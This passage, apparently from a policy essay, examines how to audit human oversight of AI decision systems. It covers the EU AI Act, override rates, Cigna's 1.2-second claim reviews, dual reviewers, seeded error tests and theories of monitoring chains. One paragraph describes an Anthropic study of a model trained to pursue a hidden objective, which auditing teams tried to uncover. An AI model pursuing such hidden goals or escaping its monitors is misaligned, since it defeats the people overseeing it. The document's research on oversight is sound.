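| 4. If she finds the same fault three times in a day, she stops the system for that type of application within an hour and tells the head of the office | Override log, suspension log, message receipt | Compare the times of the third override and the stop; at most 60 minutes apart |
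| 5. The office's reviewers catch at least 80 per cent of wrongly recommended refusals | Fresh decisions by outside experts | Experts decide 1,000 of the cases without seeing the original result; reviewers had overridden at least 80 per cent of those the system got wrong |

The sample in duty 2 is large enough to be useful. If caseworkers had skipped the documents in 5 per cent of refusals, 60 random files would include at least one skipped case about 95 per cent of the time.

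Each duty also leaves out something the vague phrase covered. Duty 1 leaves out wrongful approvals, and colleagues who used to mention oddities may decide that doing so is now someone else's job. But it does settle who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues tried a template for documenting oversight of a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

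Under Duty 2, anything the caseworker can't put in a note is lost. An experienced caseworker may sense that someone else wrote the applicant's letter, but the form requires her to state a fact. Writing notes also takes time she could have spent reading.

Duty 3 does not cover small differences, although an applicant whose income is close to the limit can lose the whole benefit over a £40 overstatement. The clause about other reasons lets the caseworker use her judgement. However, an auditor can check only that she gave a reason when she overrode a refusal, not whether she should have found a reason to override one she let stand.

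Duty 4 sets a one-hour limit where the AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a risky system "without undue delay". Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, ask how a company would prove that it had acted without undue delay, and suggest recording the time between the first sign of a risk and the suspension. They also ask what the log would show if the first attempt to notify the authorities failed. The duty's fixed trigger ignores severity, so three trivial faults stop the system but a single disastrous one doesn't.

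Duty 5 comes closest to what applicants care about, but it takes a lot of expert time. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, the experts have to decide 1,000 cases to find about 50 errors, which takes 500 hours at half an hour per case. It also measures the office rather than the caseworker, because the sample would include too few errors for any one caseworker. Someone who catches 80 per cent of errors on average will catch six or fewer out of ten about 12 per cent of the time by chance.

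The office should keep the old phrase as an open clause alongside the five duties, even though nobody can audit it.

### Why override rates mislead

Measuring outcomes takes a lot of work, so a manager may count overrides instead. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One caseworker reads the files carefully, while another overrides about 50 recommendations at random.

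| | Careful caseworker | Random caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | about 50 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Wrong decisions after her review | 20 | about 95 |

The two caseworkers have the same override rate, but the careful one has a detection rate of 80 per cent, while the one who overrides at random has a detection rate of about 5 per cent. The random overrides also leave almost twice as many wrong decisions as there would have been without review.

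Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out real signals from noise. Judging an overseer's performance requires both the share of errors she catches and the share of correct outputs she wrongly rejects. The override rate mixes the two, and it also changes when the system changes. If the provider cuts the number of errors from 50 to 10, a perfect overseer's override rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and a manager might think she has become lazy. If he sets her a target of 5 per cent, the easiest way for her to reach it is to behave like the random caseworker.

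The override rate can still prove that an overseer failed, because she can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations she overrides. If experts estimate that 50 recommendations were wrong and she overrode five, she caught at most 10 per cent of the errors, whatever she wrote in her notes. A high override rate doesn't prove that she caught many errors, because she may have overridden correct recommendations.

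### Review times at Cigna

Review times have the same limitation. In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the health insurer Cigna that flagged claims in which the procedure didn't match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. The company's doctors then signed off on the denials. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

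That comes to about 100 hours. Three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours. The doctors therefore can't have read most of the files, and an auditor could conclude this without medical knowledge.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology rather than AI, and said that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. That may be true, but a patient who has already had a test still has to pay for it. Cigna also didn't explain in its reply how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Its best defence would be that the denials were correct. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a mismatch may justify refusal without anyone opening the file. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and a policyholder who was promised a doctor's judgement hasn't received it.

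Policyholders made roughly that argument in a lawsuit they filed in California federal court in July 2023. In 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. The judge was ruling on whether the claims were good enough to proceed, so the decision didn't establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

An auditor should also ask for the time spent on each claim, not only the average. The doctors could have spent two minutes on each of 3,000 claims and almost no time on the other 297,000, and the average would still have been 1.2 seconds. Individual times would reveal this and show whether the longer reviews went to the difficult claims. Long times, however, are weak evidence of care, because if the benefits office required three minutes per file, a caseworker could open one and do something else until the time had passed.

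### When two reviewers share one mistake

Article 14(5) of the AI Act adds a second reviewer to make human review more reliable. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can lift the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

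The protection depends on the word "separately". Suppose each reviewer fails to notice 20 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, both will miss the same false match in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the rate is 20 per cent, the same as for one reviewer, and if the second copies half the time, it is 12 per cent.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can make the same mistakes, because some photographs are harder than others. Suppose half the images are blurred, and each reviewer misses 35 per cent of the false matches in blurred images and 5 per cent in clear ones. Each reviewer misses 20 per cent overall, but both miss about 6 per cent, rather than the 4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both reviewers to agree also loses more true matches, nearly 10 per cent if each wrongly rejects 5 per cent.

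An auditor can test for copying without knowing which matches were false. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of false matches would disagree on about 320 of every 1,000, while a reviewer who copies would never disagree. If the system produces a fair number of false matches and two reviewers agree on every one of several thousand cases, they are probably not working independently. The deployer can make copying harder by hiding each reviewer's answer until the other has answered, and by not pairing junior employees with the managers who appraise them.

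### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether a company complies with Article 14. A checklist turns the article into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the company has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test has overseers work with the system for a set time and measures whether they notice and correct bad outputs.

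Checklists are cheap, but Langer and colleagues warn that a company can pass one without having effective oversight. They also doubt that anyone could write a complete list, because an auditor could always add another item about the overseer's skills or shift length. Experiments provide real evidence of effectiveness, but they require people trained in behavioural research, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test, since a software update or a new member of staff could change the result.

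They suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment only where the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This would save money, but it would miss the worrying case of an office that ticks every box and catches nothing, because that office's checklist result would be clear. It would be safer to choose offices for experiments partly at random and partly by how much harm an error could do.

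Longer checklists don't entirely solve the problem. Punzi and colleagues, working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, broke down the Act's requirements for providers of recruitment systems into 94 items and 488 questions, with examples of suitable evidence. One question is which tools help recruiters interpret a candidate's score, and the suggested evidence is the output of such a tool. That output would prove the tool exists, but not that a recruiter using it would recognise a bad score.

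A checklist can still expose a missing responsibility or a log that nobody keeps, and it gives small companies some idea of what the law requires. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. This is harder for a company that has to write down its tests and thresholds in advance.

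### Can anyone prove awareness of automation bias?

Article 14's requirement that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias is especially hard to audit. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness is a state of mind. It can still be proved, since criminal courts regularly decide what a defendant intended. But providers may be tempted to treat the duty as one of notification and display a warning about automation bias every morning.

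Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view a measure that leaves overseers as biased as before doesn't satisfy it. If overseers show automation bias, this could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed.

The bias is hard to prove in a single case. Suppose 100 caseworkers see a file with a wrong recommendation and 30 of them confirm it. Another 100 see the same file without a recommendation, and 10 make the same mistake. The recommendation probably caused about 20 of the 30 errors, but nobody can tell whether a particular caseworker is one of the 20 or would have been wrong anyway. A court usually sees only one caseworker's decision.

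Repeating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much for a lawsuit. A standard psychological test might be cheaper, but none exists yet for automation bias, and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious prejudice predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only practical method for now. An expert could examine the training material, the screen design and the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. This seems right, though it favours whoever can afford the better expert, which in a dispute between an applicant and a software company is probably the company.

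The Act also places the explicit duty on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and fatigue. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to assign competent and supported overseers should include making them aware of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes.

Laux and Ruschemeier would also like the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, which would oblige companies to keep up with new findings. This would make auditing harder because the requirement would keep changing. One solution is a dated checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists revise every year or two, so that a company knows which version applies. Laux and Ruschemeier mention a psychologist-verified checklist as a cheaper alternative to testing every oversight scheme.

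### Standards in preparation

Technical standards will largely determine what auditors look for. Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but following a draft does not create this presumption.

Human oversight was late to get its own standard. In February 2026 the German technology association VDE still described it as part of EN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency. By March, the Serbian standards institute ISS (2026) listed a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. The draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May and now covers only logging. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body published the draft of Part 3, by then devoted to human oversight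 alone, on 7 August and accepted public comments until 7 October.

The draft's contents list, also from DIN, is encouraging in places. It lists sections on how quickly an overseer needs to react, what to do when she is overloaded, and how to raise awareness of automation bias and test for it. For biometric systems, it lists "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", and Article 14(5) depends on that independence. But awareness and testing together take up less than a page of a document of about 30, and it would be hard to fit a demanding test into that space.

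According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is also mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It includes a section on measures that deployers carry out, but the benefits office's staffing and quotas are at the edge of its scope.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips the final vote after a positive round of comments. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version. If Part 3 takes this route, auditors may have to work with any known faults in the draft until it is revised.

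The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight of AI systems. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft international standard, open to comment from the German public until 16 February 2026. It can help a company design its oversight, but it offers guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor would struggle to fail a company for ignoring it.

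### Meaningful and token involvement

Data protection law already had to distinguish real human decisions from nominal ones. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The restriction doesn't apply if a human makes the decision, so a company has a reason to claim that one did.

European regulators warned that companies can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human who has no actual influence on the result. They said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. They also told companies to record how far a human is involved, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of the processing. An auditor can check the authority and the record fairly easily, but actual influence is harder to check because a reviewer who agrees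 with an accurate system may never need to change anything.

Courts have examined whether formal oversight arrangements worked in practice. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to block several drivers' accounts after its software had flagged possible fraud. Uber said its employees had made the decisions, but the court found the company hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. This put the burden of proof on Uber, which had the records. That is sensible, because a blocked driver can't find out what an employee in another country read before deciding.

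Later that year, the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read this as applying even when a bank employee has real power to decide otherwise. A deployer could therefore meet the AI Act's human oversight requirements and still make automated decisions under the GDPR.

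It is hard to tell from approval rates alone whether a bank draws strongly on a score. If its employees approve 95 per cent of applicants with good scores and 3 per cent of those with bad ones, they may be copying the score, or they may have examined each file and found that the score was usually right. The informative files are those in which other evidence clearly contradicts the score. If 200 applicants had bad scores because the agency had confused them with someone else, and their files clearly showed the mistake, 190 refusals would be strong evidence of copying.

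Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" much further, but it lets the government specify by regulation what counts.

The same Act permits most automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, including a way to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British company therefore has less to lose by admitting that a decision was automated, so it may be less tempted to employ a token human. But the person who reviews a contested decision could also be a token, so auditors now need to test for this at the review stage.

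### Duties with no agreed right answer

An auditor can count errors only if she knows the right answers. Article 14 also gives overseers the task of protecting fundamental rights, and Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. Without agreement on which outcomes were unfair, an auditor can't calculate what share of them the overseer caught.

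Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring system. The provider considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the overseer might reasonably think the shortlist is fair. The provider's threshold doesn't bind her, because European discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context. Legal proceedings have no standard outside the procedure, since a judgment can be checked only through another legal procedure.

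This is a serious objection to grading overseers on fairness with a single score. It is a weaker objection to auditing them at all, because much of their work involves questions with right answers, such as whether an applicant's income was £900 or whether the person on camera was the wanted man. Correcting mistakes on these questions also protects people's rights.

In disputed cases, an auditor can check the procedure. In the hiring example, she could ask whether the company chose its measure of fairness before it saw the results, whether the overseer noticed the 75 per cent, and whether the overseer gave reasons for accepting the shortlist or passed it to someone who could change it. Appeal courts often do something similar when they examine whether a judge heard both sides and explained the decision. But an overseer can follow every step, including writing good reasons, and still approve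 a discriminatory shortlist.

A panel can separate the clear cases from the disputed ones. Suppose ten qualified people decide 100 files independently, and at least nine of them agree on each of 70 files. The auditor can measure the overseer's detection rate on those 70 and examine only her reasons on the other 30. However, the panel members may share a prejudice, which their agreement would hide. The 30 disputed files would also probably include some of the cases that matter most for people's rights.

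Auditors can catch some shared prejudices by testing for consistency. They can give reviewers two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the decisions differ. If reviewers regularly invite Thomas to an interview and reject Fatima, the auditor doesn't need to know whether the qualifications deserved an interview, because the right decision was the same for both.

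## Testing overseers without controlling them

Auditors usually arrive after an office has begun to rely on its overseers. By then, applicants may have lost benefits for a year because of mistakes nobody caught. Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks public agencies should have to show that their oversight works before they depend on it.

### Green's demand for evidence

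*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion. Green argues that people mostly can't perform the tasks these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because the agency and the vendor can point to a human reviewer and avoid responsibility for the harm.

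He would put the burden on the institution instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support its plan for human oversight with experiments. The public would then review that evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. The agency would also have to keep monitoring the results.

In the benefits office, such an experiment might use 200 old applications whose correct outcomes are known. Some caseworkers would decide them with the algorithm's help, others would decide them without it, and the algorithm would also decide them on its own. If the caseworkers who used the algorithm made as many errors as it made on its own, the office could not call them a safeguard.

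Later research mostly supports Green's doubts. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still prevent a few disasters, but the finding suggests that adding a person doesn't guarantee improvement. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) gives a similar warning.

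Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with some successes. At a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Sterz and colleagues also describe a system that proposes a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set, which makes decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

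These successes do little to weaken Green's proposal, because if oversight works in one arrangement and fails in another, an agency has more reason to test its own arrangement.

Before the EU adopted its AI Act, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for the law to require randomised trials of oversight for high-risk systems. In an experiment run by the article's author, people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The author wanted a system kept out of use if overseers could not prevent its biases. Article 14 of the Act contains no such requirement.

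One objection to Green is that agencies rarely had to prove that their old methods worked. An office might reject a useful algorithm for lack of evidence and go back to caseworkers who make more mistakes. Including the old method in the experiment, as in the benefits example, largely answers this objection.

Making an experiment resemble the job is harder. Green told the Financial Times, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Volunteers with a quiet room and half an hour per file may do far better than the same people would under that time pressure.

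Test results can also go out of date. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that overseers lose their skill because the AI does the work that used to keep them in practice. It recommends that they regularly work without the system, as pilots fly without autopilot, and that rules require a demonstrated ability to override it. A caseworker who passes a test may therefore fail it two years later, and her office will not know unless someone keeps testing her.

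### How a seeded test works

A seeded test does this during ordinary work. Someone secretly places known errors among an overseer's cases and records how many she catches.

Airports have tested their baggage inspectors this way for years through threat image projection. Rahman (2010) notes in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* that the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers in the United States, superimposes pictures of bombs on inspectors' screens. Typically, the software adds a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the inspector either stops the bag or lets it through. She then sees a message that the bomb was artificial, the picture of it disappears, and she can inspect the real bag again. The software records whether she caught the fake bomb.

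The benefits office could plant files in much the same way:

1. A tester from outside the office picks errors that have led to successful appeals, such as treating a single payment as monthly income.
2. She takes old cases whose correct outcome nobody disputes, changes the names and details, and attaches a wrong recommendation to each.
3. Software puts these files into the caseworkers' queues at random times.
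4. The caseworker confirms or overrides the recommendation, as she would with any other.
5. The software blocks the decision before the office sends a letter or payment, and tells her that the file was a test.
6. The tester divides the number of planted errors caught by the number planted.

Researchers can test an evaluator in a laboratory by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether she finds it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's training data or its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The test therefore depends on an evaluator's access as well as her skill, and a laboratory that restricts her access shouldn't be able to blame her if she fails.

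### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a caseworker catches all 29 planted errors. If her true detection rate were 90 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7 per cent. With a lower rate, it would be smaller. The tester can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that her detection rate is above 90 per cent. Catching 28 out of 28 would not be enough, because the chance of that would be 5.2 per cent.

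The number of errors needed rises quickly with the standard. The last column of the table shows how many cases she would have to review, on average, to encounter that many natural errors if 1 per cent of the system's outputs are wrong.

| Detection rate the tester wants to establish | Errors she must catch without a miss | Cases needed to meet that many natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80 per cent | 14 | 1,400 |
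| Above 90 per cent | 29 | 2,900 |
| Above 95 per cent | 59 | 5,900 |
| Above 99 per cent | 299 | 29,900 |

At 50 cases a day, the caseworker would need 58 working days to review 2,900 cases, and experts would need about 1,450 hours to find the errors among them. If the tester plants errors instead, the tester already knows the answers and the caseworker has only 29 extra files to read.

Missing one planted error doesn't show that a caseworker is bad. Someone who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29. To allow one miss and still establish a catch rate above 90 per cent, a tester needs to plant 46 errors.

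### Realism, secrecy and safe removal

The 95 per cent confidence applies only to errors like the planted ones. If every planted file contains an obvious arithmetic mistake, a perfect score is no evidence that the caseworker would notice a forged letter. Past appeals are a good source of realistic errors, but they contain only the errors that somebody discovered. The tester can add errors found by expert reviews of randomly chosen files and invent others.

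A realistic picture may also test only part of the job. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, whereas a picture of a bomb on a screen tests only whether one inspector spots it. Similarly, a planted file may show that a caseworker notices errors, but not that her override reaches the applicant.

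Planting errors also makes errors more common. If the office adds 29 planted errors to 1,000 files that already contain ten natural ones, the share of wrong recommendations rises from 1 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. This matters because people tend to miss rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

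A caseworker may be more alert during the test than after it. The office can avoid this by continuing to plant a few errors indefinitely. The test then measures her normal alertness, and the planted errors may help her catch real ones.

Employees should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. A permanent programme would be hard to keep secret, and knowing about it should make them more careful. If all the planted applicants have the same postcode, caseworkers will soon learn to recognise the tests by it. The tester can check for such clues by mixing planted and real files and asking experienced staff to separate them. If they do better than chance, she needs to make the planted files harder to distinguish from real ones.

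The manager shouldn't know which files are planted either, because he may want his office to pass. Someone outside the office can keep the list, along with a sealed record that lets auditors remove the planted files from the logs later.

Removing a planted test is easy at an airport because the bomb exists only in a picture. In the benefits office, a planted file could lead to a real letter if the software failed. Using invented applicants limits the damage, and the tester can compare the number of files planted and removed each day. In a hospital, nobody should plant a false result in a real patient's record, because another doctor might act on it before the tester removed it. The provider must also exclude planted files from any retraining data, or the system may learn from the invented errors.

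### Sensitivity and threshold

A caseworker who rejects every recommendation catches every planted error, even if she can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore uses signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from her threshold (how suspicious she has to be before she acts).

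In a hypothetical example, every recommendation makes the caseworker suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion averages 0 for correct recommendations and 2 for wrong ones, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, which is 2.

If she overrides whenever her suspicion is above 1, she catches 84 per cent of the errors and rejects 16 per cent of the correct recommendations. If she overrides only when it is above 2, she catches 50 per cent of the errors and rejects 2.3 per cent of the correct recommendations. The table applies these rates to 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

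| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 42 | 25 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 25 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 151 | 22 |
| Wrong decisions after her review | 159 | 47 |

If all mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold of 2 is much better, though it barely improves on the 50 wrong decisions the system would make alone. If a missed error is nine times as harmful as a needless override, the lower threshold does slightly better, with a total harm of 223 instead of 247. Whoever sets the overseer's goals, not the tester, should decide how much weight each kind of mistake gets.

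Signal detection can also help reveal pressure on an overseer. Suppose the manager begins to complain about overrides and the caseworker moves her threshold from 1 to 2. Her detection rate falls from 84 to 50 per cent, although she is as skilled as before. A tester who looked only at that rate might send her for training, but one who saw that her false alarms had also fallen would suspect that she had become more cautious about overriding, and could ask why. If her detection rate had fallen while false alarms rose, lost skill or lack of time would be a more likely explanation.

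Pressure can raise a reviewer's threshold for reporting an error, and so can the rarity of errors. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rare targets mostly make people more reluctant to report one, rather than less able to see it. The tester would therefore have to rule out a change in the system's error rate before blaming the manager. She also needs files whose recommendations she knows to be correct, since planted errors alone can't measure false alarms.

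The approach is harder to use for unfair outputs, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker also discuss. If a system refuses slightly too many women, each refusal may look reasonable on its own. Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring can succeed only if the overseer can detect the relevant cues. Here there may be no cue in any single file, so even a very skilled caseworker would need to compare figures for men and women.

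### The tester's power over the overseer

Good tests make overseers more accountable, but whoever runs them can also use them for control. Suppose a law allows the office to remove a caseworker only for incapacity, and the manager defines this as missing any of 29 planted errors. A caseworker who catches 95 per cent of errors would fail 77 per cent of the time. One who catches 99 per cent would fail a quarter of the time, and if the manager tested her four times a year, she would have a 69 per cent chance of failing at least once that year. The manager could therefore remove almost anyone and cite a test result as the reason.

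He could also give the hardest files to the caseworker he dislikes, or test her in the week she returns from sick leave. Even if he never dismisses anyone, his choice of errors influences what overseers look for. A laboratory that tested its evaluators with planted cyberattacks could soon have evaluators who were excellent at finding cyberattacks but rarely looked for anything else.

Having an independent body run the tests doesn't help much if that body can end overseers' careers. Overseers would then have less to fear from the laboratory but more to fear from the tester, which may have its own opinions about which dangers are serious. Not testing overseers avoids these problems but leaves the public with no way to know whether they catch anything.

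A simple precaution is to test the arrangement rather than the individual where possible. The tester can publish the detection rate for the whole office and give each caseworker her own results in private. This fits Green's proposal that the institution prove its oversight works. The office-wide rate wouldn't identify a caseworker who catches nothing, so someone must be able to see very poor individual results. The office can reduce the danger of misuse by fixing the threshold for that access, the number of tests and the types of error in advance, and by assigning planted files at random.

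### Who checks the checker?

If a tester must watch the overseer, it seems that someone must also watch the tester, and so on without end. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested arranging the watchers in a circle, so that B watches A, C watches B and A watches C. But A might go easy on C, hoping that C will go easy on B and that B will then go easy on A.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studies a chain that never loops back to an earlier checker. The first checker investigates a possible crime, and each later one investigates whether the previous checker made an accusation without evidence. Investigating takes effort and sometimes fails to uncover wrongdoing. Nobody in the model is motivated by conscience, and a checker who catches the previous one can accept a bribe to keep quiet.

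A checker who has made a false accusation would pay a bribe of up to the amount of her fine to avoid exposure, so the next checker's reward for exposing her must be at least as large as that fine. But a large reward tempts the next checker to make accusations without investigating, and only a larger fine can deter that. The checker after her then needs a reward to match the larger fine, so the rewards keep growing.

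If an investigation costs 10, uncovers wrongdoing half the time, and no reward can exceed 100, Strulovici's proof implies that each reward must be at least 5 per cent larger than the last. Starting from 10, the reward would have to pass 100 after 45 more checkers. It can't, so truthful checking must break down somewhere along the chain. A checker who knows that nobody will honestly check her has no reason to investigate, so the checker before her has no reason to either, and so on back to the first.

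Strulovici concludes that when rewards are limited and neighbours can collude, "no one" guards the guardians. He takes this as a sign of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour, which seems fair, since real auditors often have a conscience. He adds that having several people at each step might make collusion harder, though they would then have to agree on what they found. For AI oversight, the result is mainly a reason not to add another layer of review whenever the last one falls short.

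### Rahman's answer

In a 2012 paper, the economist Rahman offers a way to stop the regress. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it every night and report whether the money matches the bills.

If Ann pays Bob a fixed wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can invent one, and if she pays it for reporting none, he can do so without opening the till. Rahman proposes that Ann secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others, only if he reports none.

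Suppose counting takes Bob effort worth 1, and Ann takes money on 10 per cent of nights. Under the payments in Rahman's model, she pays him 10 for correctly reporting a mismatch and about 1.11 for correctly reporting that nothing is missing. If Bob never counts, he earns 1 a night on average whichever report he makes, because 0.1 × 10 and 0.9 × 1.11 both come to 1. If he counts, he earns 2 on average, minus 1 for the effort, so he is equally well off either way. Slightly higher payments would make him prefer to count.

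The planted shortages measure Bob's work and give him a reason to do it. Ann doesn't need another employee to watch Bob, because she already knows the right answer on the nights she took money. Rahman finds the same principle in many places. Retailers send mystery shoppers to evaluate their staff, and police departments have dropped wallets near officers to see whether they hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, employers mix in images whose quality they already know.

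### The assumptions behind it

The scheme depends on several conditions, some of which AI oversight may not meet:

- Ann must keep her promise to pay. If she denied having taken the money, Bob would lose his wage for an honest report. An independent record of planted errors would prevent this.
- Bob must not learn when she took it. If whoever knows about the planted shortages tells him, he can collect his wages without counting. Rahman admits that his contracts do not withstand this kind of collusion.
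- The payments must be large enough, and Bob must not mind the risk of losing them. If Ann took money on only 1 per cent of nights, the reward for a correctly reported mismatch would have to rise to 100. If she can't pay more than 20 or fine him, she must take money on at least 5 per cent of nights.
- Bob must have no easier way to get the same results. Rahman proves that no payment can discourage a profitable shortcut if it produces exactly the same pattern of reports as honest work. If caseworkers can recognise planted files by their postcode, a higher bonus will only make them look at postcodes more carefully.

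The till example also has a problem with real errors. If a waiter steals money on a night when Ann took none, Bob will find a mismatch, report it honestly and lose his wage. This hardly matters if the threat of discovery stops waiters from stealing. But AI systems make mistakes unintentionally, so no threat deters those mistakes. A benefits office that assumed every recommendation it had not planted was correct would punish the caseworker for finding the errors it employs her to find. It should therefore grade her only on planted files and files that experts have checked.

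The most important assumption is that Ann wants Bob to be careful, because she owns the restaurant and loses money when the till is short. A laboratory that would rather not hear about faults could plant very few or make them too easy to find. Strulovici points out that Rahman's method is also open to corruption between the principal, who plants the deviations, and the party under observation. For instance, a regulator might tell a friendly laboratory when its evaluators will face a test. Rahman's scheme therefore works best when the planting is controlled by someone who suffers from undetected faults, or at least represents those who do.

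### Judging procedure rather than conclusions

A tester has less power over an overseer if it can't punish her for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. US federal judges have some protection of this kind. People can complain about a judge's misconduct, but a ruling they think is wrong doesn't count as misconduct in itself.

If a tester graded the laboratory evaluator's conclusions about a disputed danger, it could enforce its own view. It can instead check whether she ran the tests she reported, kept the results and disclosed those that didn't support her conclusion. A second team can repeat some of her tests, as the back-checks in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. Planted faults can still show whether her methods work, provided a failure leads to better methods or access before it affects her contract.

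Tests of the caseworker should cover her conclusions as well as her procedure. The tester can judge her conclusions on planted files, because someone fixed the answers beforehand and grading her against them doesn't penalise her opinion about a live case. On disputed files, the tester can judge only her procedure.

Testers can also use procedural rules to control overseers. Almost any six-month investigation contains a missing note or a late form, and a hostile tester will find it. The rules should therefore distinguish slips that could have changed the result from those that couldn't, and testers should apply them equally to evaluators who found problems and those who didn't.

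### Separating appeal from discipline

A court of appeal can reverse a judge's decision without cutting her pay. An overseer needs similar protection, because some of her decisions will be wrong even if she does her job well, and she will stop overriding the system if each reversal counts against her.

In the benefits office, one team could correct individual decisions while a second dealt with misconduct and poor performance. The appeals team would not routinely pass on names. A caseworker whose overrides were reversed in five appeals would face no penalty, but if she also did very badly on planted files, the second team could examine her work. This separation means the second team misses some information, since 40 reversals in a year might reveal a real problem. An agreed number of reversals could trigger an inquiry, as long as it took account of the number and difficulty of her cases.

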